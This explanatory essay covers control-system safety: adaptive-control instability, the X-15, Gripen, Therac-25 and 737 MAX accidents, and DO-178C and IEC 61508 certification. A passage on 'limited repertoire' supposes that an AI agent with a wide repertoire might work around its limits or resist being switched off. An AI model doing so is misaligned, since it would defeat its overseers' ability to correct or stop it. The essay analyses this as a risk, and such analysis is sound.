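An adaptive controller changes its own settings as it runs, so it seems to need less prior knowledge of the plant. In the late 1970s, researchers proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable even if the designer did not know the plant's coefficients. The proofs still assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between a command and its effect.

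Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) that no physical system meets this assumption exactly, since there is always some further fast lag. They simulated an algorithm designed for a plant with a single one-second lag, but gave the plant two more lags of about a fifteenth of a second each.

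| Target | Disturbance to the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating at 16.1 radians per second | None | Unstable |
| Oscillating at 8 radians per second | None | No instability seen |
| Constant | Oscillating at 16.1 radians per second | Unstable |
| Constant | Oscillating at 8 radians per second | Unstable after a long drift |
| Zero | Constant | Unstable after a longer drift |

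The last two results are the most worrying, because a factory or aircraft can hardly avoid small persistent disturbances. The algorithm changes its settings as long as there is an error, so it never stops if a disturbance leaves an error that the controller cannot remove. The output looks steady while the controller's gain slowly rises, until the gain is too high for a plant with the additional lags. Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only delayed this.

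They advised using these algorithms only with a safety net, such as a backup controller known to be stable. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström wrote that several practical systems already used a remedy, which was to stop adapting when the incoming signals carried too little information. In the timeline given by IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers first modified the algorithms to prevent these instabilities and only later obtained guaranteed margins. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues still called the issue a long-standing problem when they solved it for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

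### The X-15 crash of 1967

The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that predated most of this theory. The aircraft flew from dense air to the edge of space, so the effect of its tail surfaces varied from strong to almost nothing. The MH-96 raised its gain until the loop was on the verge of oscillating, then held it there. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) lists as one of the controller's advantages that designers did not need accurate prior knowledge of the aerodynamics. NASA considered the MH-96 superior to the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

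The controller still depended on other properties of the plant. The linkages had slack, which delayed the drop in gain as the aircraft returned to thicker air. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and they could move at no more than 26° per second. On two flights the pitch loop used up all the available movement, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 to about 261,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, while controllers on the ground told him he was looking good. The aircraft's nose drifted to the right. Adams's main attitude instrument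 had two modes, and the evidence suggests that he mistook one for the other. NASA (2015) identifies the instrument's lack of a mode indicator as a primary contributing factor in the accident.

According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), the aircraft went into a spin at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. About half a minute after Adams reported the spin, the aircraft came out of it upside down in a 45° dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

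Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation. They conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that ground control could probably have saved the flight by aborting it. They also conclude that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had followed procedure and disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. The tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known. NASA's 2015 account lists it among several faults that specialists had considered harmless in isolation.

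The three X-15s come close to a controlled comparison of adaptive flight control. The third aircraft, which had it, crashed once in 65 flights, while the other two made 134 flights without a fatal accident. But if a single crash had been equally likely on every flight, there would still have been about a one in three chance of it happening to the third aircraft, which also had different instruments. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

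In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced Adams's flight in simulation and proposed a provably correct adaptive controller to replace the MH-96. Better theory might well have prevented the final oscillation, but it would not have helped Adams recognize which mode his instrument was in. The evidence for the new controller also comes from a simulation, which is itself a plant model.

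### The Gripen crashes

The JAS 39 Gripen is a Swedish fighter that is unstable without its controller. On 2 February 1989, a prototype crashed on landing during one of its first test flights, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. Stein attributes the crash to oscillations that grew once the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. The control hardware reportedly worked as intended.

A control surface moving at its maximum speed falls behind the controller's commands, which acts much like added lag. Small commands never push the surface to this limit, so a loop can be stable in every test that uses them and still diverge after a large command. Stein showed this in a simulation of another unstable aircraft, the X-29. Its response to small commands overshot but settled. Once commands were large enough to drive the surfaces to their maximum speed, a slightly larger one was enough to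 make the aircraft diverge.

Engineers redesigned the Gripen's control laws, but another Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. The next redesign succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996. The designers probably knew how fast the control surfaces could move, because this is easy to measure. They more likely went wrong by relying on linear analysis in conditions where it no longer applied, and the first redesign did not fully correct this.

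### Stein's argument about unstable plants

Stein argued that control theorists had come to value mathematical rigour above physical consequences while society was trusting them with more dangerous machines. Unstable plants are harder to control than stable ones, and engineers can calculate how much harder. These plants need a working controller at all times, and if their actuators are limited, they can recover only from limited disturbances.

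The calculation uses a result from Hendrik Bode. Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies and amplifies it at others. If S is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect at each frequency, the integral of ln S over all frequencies is zero for a stable plant with a stable controller. For a plant whose errors grow as e^(pt), the integral is at least πp with any controller. The designer can therefore move the amplification to other frequencies but cannot eliminate it, which Stein compared to moving dirt when digging a ditch.

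In practice the designer can move the amplification only within the range of frequencies where the loop behaves as the model predicts. Stein called the top of this range, B, the available bandwidth. If the designer spreads the amplification evenly over the range, it is at least e^(πp/B). The larger the amplification, the smaller the model error that can make the loop unstable.

| System | p (per second) | B (radians per second) | Least amplification |
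|---|---|---|---|
| Person balancing a 4-foot stick | 2.8 | 12 | 2.1 |
| Person balancing a 1-foot stick | 5.7 | 12 | 4.4 |
| X-29 aircraft | 6 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Stein's rule of thumb | Any | 10 times p | 1.4 |

The X-29 was about as unstable as the 1-foot stick, but its computers and actuators were faster than a person's hand. Even so, once Stein allowed for the performance the aircraft needed, the figure rose to about 1.75, and the best achievable phase margin was about 35° instead of the required 45°. Several design teams discovered this only late in the project, because their software produced optimal controllers without showing how little room for error remained. The aircraft flew with an exemption from the specification and completed 374 flights without incident. The margins measured in flight were close to the calculated ones. Good knowledge of the plant seems to have partly made up for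 thin margins.

Stein's other main example was the Chernobyl reactor, which was stable at its normal power of 3,200 megawatts of heat but unstable at low power. At low power, more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which produced still more steam. Rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts. During a test in April 1986, the operators held the reactor at about 200 megawatts, with most of the control rods withdrawn and some automatic shutdown circuits switched off. When the power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted its rods at full speed, but this was too slow to stop the rise. A model that was accurate at full power would have been badly wrong under the conditions that night.

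### Why many loops work with crude models

The factories in the previous section are strong evidence that controllers don't generally need accurate models, since hardly any of their processes had one. Feedback explains how the factories managed without them. Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier* lists making good systems from bad components as one of the things feedback can do. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by 10,000, and a feedback circuit subtracts a tenth of the output from the input. The overall gain is 10,000/1,001, or 9.990. If the amplifier ages and its own gain falls by half, the overall gain falls only to 9.980.

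Similarly, in NASA's X-15 simulator, the MH-96 control system kept the aircraft easy enough to fly even with aerodynamic coefficients that would otherwise have made it uncontrollable. Feedback compensated for large errors in these coefficients, but it could not make the tail surfaces move faster.

Feedback best corrects for ignorance of the plant when the plant is stable by itself. With a = −1 in the earlier example, an error dies away even if the controller is far too weak or stops working. The main danger is therefore a controller that is too strong, which operators can correct by trial and error.

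### Which plants need an accurate model

A plant needs an accurate model if it is unstable and its errors grow quickly relative to the controller's response speed, if the controller has to act almost as fast as the plant's delays and vibrations allow, or if the plant operates near its actuators' limits. The model has to be accurate about the features that could make the loop fail, which in the aircraft crashes included the maximum speed of the control surfaces. Slow, stable plants with actuators well within their limits can be controlled using a rough estimate of how strongly and how soon they respond, or by tuning the controller by trial and error.

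Engineers can often choose whether to build a stable or an unstable plant. The Airbus A320 is fly-by-wire, but Stein notes that the aircraft itself is not unstable in the way the Gripen is. Boeing's designers told him they did not expect to build unstable airliners, except possibly supersonic ones. Most power reactors also have stabilising effects in their fuel and moderator, according to the European Nuclear Society's *A Nuclear Reactor*. Airliners also have very good models, so their safety record cannot show how much stability and model quality each contributed.

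## Bounded actuator authority

A controller with a wrong plant model or a software bug may still be harmless if it is too weak to do damage. A controller's authority is the largest effect it can have on its plant. Limiting authority protects people from undiscovered faults, but it also limits what the controller can do when it is working correctly.

### How engineers limit authority

The simplest limit is the size of the actuator. Suppose a house loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. If a thermostat fails and leaves a 5-kilowatt boiler running, the house can get no more than 25 degrees warmer than outdoors. On a 10 °C day it would level off at 35 °C, whereas a 10-kilowatt boiler would take it to 60 °C. But the smaller boiler can't keep the house at 20 °C when it is colder than −5 °C outside, while the larger one could do so down to −30 °C.

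Engineers can also limit a controller without changing its actuator. A software limit cuts off any command above a set value. It costs almost nothing, and a programmer can raise it as easily as set it. A hardware interlock, such as the door switch on a microwave oven, physically blocks an action unless some condition holds. A relief valve acts on the plant itself. On a boiler, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure passes a set level, and then steam escapes whatever the controller commands. A human override lets an operator overpower the controller or disconnect it.

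A bug in the control program can't enlarge a boiler or hold a relief valve shut, but it may well bypass a limit written into the same program. An override works only if the operator notices the problem in time and knows which switch to use. Operators can also defeat a limit, as they did at Chernobyl by switching off automatic shutdown circuits. Stein argued that these circuits would have had time to save the plant, and criticised the designers for not using hardware to enforce the rule against running at low power.

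### What a limit does to an unstable plant

With a = 1, the unstable plant from the discussion of plant models obeys x′ = x + u, where x is the error and u is the controller's output. Suppose u must stay between −2 and 2.

If the error is 1, the strongest correction gives x′ = 1 − 2 = −1, and the error shrinks. If the error is 3, the same correction gives x′ = 3 − 2 = 1, and the error still grows. The boundary is at 2, where full correction only holds the error steady. By symmetry, there is another at −2.

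Under full correction, an error that starts at x₀ follows x = 2 + (x₀ − 2)eᵗ, so it shrinks if x₀ is below 2 and grows if it is above. An error of 1.9 reaches zero by time 3.0, but an error of 2.1 has grown to 4.0 by then. No controller could bring the larger error back to zero, because u = −2 is the strongest correction available.

The earlier proof that the controller u = −2x corrects every error assumed that u could be as large as necessary. With u limited, the controller's region of attraction shrinks from the whole state space to the states between −2 and 2.

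A steady disturbance d, such as a constant wind, shifts this range. The equation becomes x′ = x + u + d, and the recoverable states lie between −2 − d and 2 − d. If d is 1.5, the controller can't recover from any error above 0.5. If d is more than 2, the error grows without limit even if it starts at zero.

Stein shows that every unstable linear plant whose actuators are limited in range or speed has states from which it cannot recover. Designers of such systems therefore have to restrict operator commands and check that the worst disturbance they expect will not push the system out of its region of attraction.

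How well a limit protects against a faulty controller also depends on the plant. Suppose the controller fails with u stuck at 2. On a stable plant, x′ = −x + u, an error that starts at zero rises towards 2 but never exceeds it. Halving the controller's authority halves the worst outcome, as with the boiler. On the unstable plant, the error follows x = 2(eᵗ − 1), which passes 10 at time 1.8. Halving the authority only postpones this to time 2.4, and it also halves the range of errors that a working controller could correct.

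Authority limits are thus a plausible explanation for the safety of thermostats and of many factory loops, whose plants settle by themselves. They can't explain the safety of an unstable fighter, because its controller needs a great deal of authority to keep it flying.

### Removing the interlocks from the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter absorbed much of the output. This beam was about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The main danger was a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

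AECL's earlier Therac-20 guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. The machine could work without its computer, which was added for convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL gave more of these safety functions to software and decided not to duplicate all the protective hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that hospitals installed eleven of the machines and that six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

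In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time one part of the program did not register changes. The turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across.

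The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed an underdose, because the radiation had overwhelmed its detectors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same error gave a second patient in Tyler a fatal overdose.

The Therac-20's software contained this error too. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that the centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, Borger traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings, which triggered the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, and nobody was hurt.

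This comes close to an experiment in removing a single safeguard, but the Therac-25 was also a new design of accelerator, and its software had more to do. The shared bug explains only the two accidents in Tyler. A different bug probably caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. A counter that could go no higher than 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped its check of the turntable. The software errors behind the other three accidents remain unknown. But the comparison for the Tyler bug doesn't depend on accident rates or on how many machines of each type were in use, because the same error occurred on both types and the hardware determined whether it blew a fuse or killed a patient.

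Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any single cause. They also fault AECL's software engineering, its slow response to reports of injuries and its risk estimates. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, a consultant recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL had not installed it when the Tyler accidents happened.

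The Therac-25 had an automatic cut-off for excessive radiation, but it triggered only after three high readings in a row. That took about 0.3 seconds, long enough for a patient to receive a lethal dose. AECL's final repair plan added interlocks for the turntable and a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one excessive pulse. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, wrote that the agency could not be certain that every dangerous software error was gone, but he was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results.

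A limit on actuator authority justifies confidence in safety only if it is independent of the software it guards against. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson notes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the control column feel heavier as a pilot pulled the nose up towards a stall. MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that carries the elevators, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

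At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6°, but Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5°. America's aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the new maximum was not four times as powerful as the old one. Even so, Indonesian investigators concluded that MCAS moved the stabiliser much further than the original safety assessment had specified, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

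KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes what the hazard assessment left out. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", so it did not have to carry out the more rigorous analyses that trace which failures could cause such an event. In the simulator, Boeing tested unwanted stabiliser movements of up to 0.6° but never 2.5°, and it did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause them. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that the pilots would undo each movement.

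Pilots undo such movements with electric trim switches on the control wheel. In the original design, releasing a switch reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, starting from the stabiliser's new position. The limit therefore applied to each command and not to their sum. If a pilot trimmed back by 1° after every 2.5° command, three rounds would leave the stabiliser 4.5° from where it started. With 0.6° commands, the same corrections would have been more than enough, so the higher limit made repetition far more dangerous.

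On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. MCAS relied on that sensor alone. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the trim switch. Boeing's assessment had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and then trim away the remaining force. After many more activations, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force and could not maintain altitude. All 189 people on board died.

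A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, about an hour and a half. When the captain turned the motor back on, the nose dropped again. This override could therefore defeat MCAS, provided the crew thought of it in time. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to have crews follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Four months later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

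Boeing then changed the limits themselves:

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | One | Two, and MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Activations | Could repeat after each use of the trim switch | One each time the angle becomes high |
| Limit on movement | Up to 2.5° per command | Up to 2.5° in total each time the angle becomes high |
| Protection of the pilots' control | None built into the limit | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |

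The last change corrects the most basic mistake. Whether 2.5° is a safe amount of authority depends on the stabiliser's current position and how much control authority the pilots have left to oppose the movement. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

The MAX is a weaker test than the Therac-25 because no airline flew a version of MCAS with the lower limit, and the reliance on one sensor, the repeated activations and the greater authority all contributed to the crashes. It does show that an authority limit can fail to prevent an accident even when the controller obeys it exactly, and that a limit in software can easily be raised beyond what the original analysis justified. AVweb's *Review Panel* summarises the report of an international panel that reviewed the aircraft's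 certification and found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

### Limited output and limited repertoire

A controller may be limited in how strongly it can act (its output) or in what kinds of action it can take (its repertoire). A thermostat that makes one on-or-off decision a minute has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences in an hour, but each one only switches a boiler on and off. The thermostat also has no representation of its owner or of its own limits, so it cannot look for a way around those limits.

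This suggests a rival explanation of the safety record: controllers have been safe mainly because their repertoires are so small, and proofs, plant models, output limits and certification mattered much less. If so, controllers with none of these four safeguards should malfunction in ordinary ways but never work around a limit or obstruct an operator to protect a goal. The same should be true of controllers with enormous power. But if engineers gave a system a much wider repertoire, including some representation of the people who supervise it, it might find ways around its limits even if each of its actions were weak.

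The accidents fit the first two predictions. The Therac-25's software controlled a lethal beam, but it harmed patients through inconsistent settings and a missed check. At Chernobyl, people switched off the shutdown circuits. MCAS repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections, but once a crew disconnected the motor, MCAS had no other way to move the stabiliser and no process that could search for one. These accidents can't be used to test the third prediction, because none of the machines had a wide repertoire of actions.

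The Therac-25 and MCAS killed people even though they had tiny repertoires of actions. A small repertoire therefore can't explain why controllers cause few accidents, and the contrast with the Therac-20 is good evidence that output limits are part of the explanation. A small repertoire does explain why controllers don't resist being corrected or switched off, which the four safeguards have much less to do with.

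Output limits also depend on the controller having a limited set of actions. A small boiler limits the temperature of a house only because the thermostat has no other source of heat. An engineer can list everything a thermostat can do and limit each action. This is much harder for an AI agent, whose permissions and sandbox have to contain actions that nobody listed in advance.

One objection is that the rival explanation only restates that controllers are narrow. If a device could plan its way around its operator, people would probably stop calling it a controller. The explanation would then be true by definition, and no controller could count as evidence against it.

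The explanation can be tested only if engineers can measure a system's repertoire separately from its behaviour. They could count its outputs, check whether its model includes the people who can switch it off, and find out whether it searches through sequences of actions or follows a fixed rule. Some industrial controllers do search, using a model of the plant to compare possible plans for the next few minutes or hours. If their models contain only temperatures, pressures and flows, the explanation predicts that they will do no more than a thermostat does to prevent being switched off. If such a controller learned to prevent a shutdown, that would be evidence against the explanation.

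Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't make the argument from controllers to advanced AI sound. If controllers are narrow by definition, then their safety record covers only narrow systems and provides little evidence of how a system with a wide repertoire would respond to an attempt to switch it off.

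## How DO-178C and IEC 61508 certify a controller

Certification is supposed to catch gaps like those in Boeing's assessment of MCAS. An authority or an independent assessor examines the evidence for a system's safety and judges whether it meets set requirements. DO-178C, which covers airborne software, and IEC 61508, which covers industrial safety systems, both require more evidence from the developer when a failure could do more harm.

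### From a hazard to a software level

Suppose a manufacturer is designing an airliner whose computers control pitch by moving the elevators, and one function lowers the nose when the aircraft is close to a stall. The safety engineers begin by considering what would happen in flight if the function stopped working, worked wrongly or acted when it shouldn't. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that losing a function is often less serious than having it work wrongly or act when it shouldn't. If this one stops working, the pilots can still avoid a stall themselves, but if it pushes the nose down just after take-off, everyone on board may die.

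Engineers call each such outcome a failure condition. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets an acceptable probability for each grade of severity, and the grade also determines the software's level under DO-178C. The table also gives the number of objectives at each level, as counted in Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015).

| Worst failure condition | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
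|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in the crew's workload | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 5 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

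The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. The stall protection's worst failure condition is catastrophic, so its software is Level A.

A mistake in grading severity weakens every later step. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as a major failure, which is allowed to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one. Boeing also relied on the crew to react quickly. The FAA now advises manufacturers that do this to verify that the crew will notice the failure and can be expected to respond correctly in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error.

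### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Rushby derives the 10⁻⁹ figure as follows. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, it has 100 such conditions in total. To keep the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life to about one, each condition can occur no more than once in a billion hours (10 million × 100).

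The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

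Fleets are now much larger. If 5,000 aircraft each flew as many hours as those in Rushby's example, and all 100 failure conditions occurred at the maximum allowed rate, there would be about 50 catastrophes. The FAA has kept this limit because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It treats the limit as an aid to engineering judgement, not a target for the accident rate.

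The FAA also requires that no single failure, however improbable, cause a catastrophe, so designers add backups. Suppose a pitch computer and its backup each fail independently once in 100,000 hours. If both work at the start of a one-hour flight, the probability that both fail during it is 10⁻¹⁰, well within the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if a failed backup can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5 per cent chance that it has already failed when the main computer fails. The probability of losing both is then 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 50 times the limit. The airline would have to check the backup every 20 hours to meet the limit.

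This arithmetic works for parts that break at random but not for software, because two computers running the same program have the same bugs and can fail at the same moment.

### Requirements, traceability and independence

DO-178C's objectives concern whether a program meets its requirements, and the document contains no calculation of how often the software will fail. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C and found that it relies on a separate safety process to supply the right requirements and the right software level. If that process supplies dangerous requirements, a developer who follows DO-178C will implement them faithfully.

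For the stall protection, the safety process might produce a system requirement that the computers lower the nose before the aircraft stalls. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement that the software command the nose down if the flaps are up and either angle-of-attack sensor reads above 14°. Low-level requirements then specify how often to read the sensors, how to filter the signal and how far to move the elevators. Programmers write source code from these, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that runs on the aircraft's computers.

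Traceability means the team records the links between all these stages. A reviewer can follow the links from a system requirement down to its code and tests, or from a line of code back up to the reason it exists. The reviewer can then find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for, which may do something nobody intended.

Some requirements have no parent because they arise during software design. For example, the programmers may decide to ignore the sensors for half a second after the computer restarts. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. The team has to send it to the safety engineers because half a second without stall protection could affect safety.

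Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. Level A requires this for 33 objectives, including checking that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and that the code complies with the low-level requirements. At Level D, the developer doesn't have to show that the low-level requirements or source code are satisfactory, and the finished program is checked directly against its high-level requirements.

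Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. One is to check any machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond to anything in the source code. The other is to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion for how thoroughly the tests exercise the program.

### How MC/DC works

The stall protection has to decide whether to command the nose down. Let A mean that the flaps are up, B that the left sensor reads high and C that the right sensor reads high. The decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but MC/DC requires only enough tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four are enough:

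| Test | A: flaps up | B: left sensor high | C: right sensor high | Command nose down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. In each pair, the outcome changes. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but typically needs only 11 tests.

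Lower levels have weaker criteria. At Level C the tests must run every statement in the program, and test 1 alone might achieve this. At Level B each decision must also evaluate to both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve. If a programmer had left out the right sensor and written "A and B", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 4 would expose the mistake.

Engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure their coverage of the code. Rushby points out that MC/DC therefore serves two purposes besides thorough testing. It requires the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code, because otherwise engineers couldn't derive enough tests from them. It also helps find code that may be unintended, because no test derived from the requirements can reach it.

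The requirement for this stall protection has "or" where it should have "and", so one faulty sensor can push the nose down, which breaks the rule against catastrophic single failures. MC/DC would not reveal the error, because all four tests take their expected results from the same requirement and would pass. Only someone who compared the requirement with the hazard would find it.

### Who approves the software

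The FAA certifies a complete aircraft or engine rather than software alone, because many dangerous situations arise from unexpected interactions between systems. Rushby cites an incident in which false signals about the thrust reversers caused an aircraft's slats to retract during take-off. Slats give the wings extra lift at low speed.

Before detailed work begins, the manufacturer and the FAA agree which regulations apply, and the manufacturer proposes how to show compliance. For software, following DO-178C is one accepted way to do this. Designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA approves but the industry pays, then do much of the checking. They review the plans, requirements, code and test results at set stages. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but notes the counter-argument that these engineers know the system better than outsiders could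 and that the FAA gains many more reviewers.

### The safety lifecycle in IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 61508, which several industries have adapted, including process manufacturing (IEC 61511) and carmaking (ISO 26262). The 2010 edition divides a system's life into 16 phases. In the early phases, engineers define the equipment, analyse its hazards and decide how much each protective measure must reduce the risk. They then plan, build, install and validate the safety system. The last phases cover operation, modification and decommissioning, and anyone who modifies the system must return to the earlier phases the change affects.

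Suppose a factory boiler has an ordinary pressure controller, a relief valve and a separate electronic system that shuts off the burner if the pressure gets too high. The controller lets the pressure rise too far once in 10 years, and the owner will accept one explosion in 200,000 years. The two protections can therefore both fail on at most one in 20,000 of these occasions. If the relief valve fails one time in 100, independently of the shutdown system, the shutdown system can fail at most one time in 200, a probability of 0.005.

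That puts the shutdown function at safety integrity level 2, or SIL 2. The standard has four levels, with SIL 4 the strictest, and two ways of stating the target:

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
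| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The low-demand column is for functions that act no more than once a year, such as the boiler's shutdown. The other column is for functions that act more often or all the time, such as an aircraft's pitch control. At one demand a year, the limits in the two columns are roughly equivalent, because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. A system that fails on one yearly demand in 1,000 therefore fails about once in 10 million hours. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is at the strict end of SIL 4.

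### Random and systematic faults

IEC 61508 separates two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures happen when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a bug, a wrong requirement or a bad maintenance procedure, and they recur whenever the same circumstances do. Replacing a broken relay with an identical one fixes a random failure, but reinstalling a program doesn't remove its bugs.

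Engineers calculate the probability of random failures. Suppose the boiler's shutdown system develops hidden, dangerous hardware faults at a rate of 2 per million hours, and staff test it once a year. On average a fault remains hidden for half a year, so the probability that the system is out of action when needed is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2, or 0.0088. This is within the SIL 2 band but exceeds the boiler's target of 0.005. Testing twice a year halves the probability to 0.0044, which meets the target.

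For systematic failures in software, the standard has tables of techniques instead. A technique may be highly recommended, recommended or not recommended at a given SIL, or the table may take no position. The entries for test coverage resemble the steps in DO-178C:

| Tests cover | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
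| Every branch | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Other tables cover the specification, the software's architecture, programming languages and later changes. Formal methods, which state requirements in mathematical language, are highly recommended for the specification only at SIL 4. Using artificial intelligence to correct faults is not recommended at SIL 2 or above. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and get the assessor's agreement. The assessor can be an independent person in the same company at SIL 1, but has to be an independent organisation at SIL 4.

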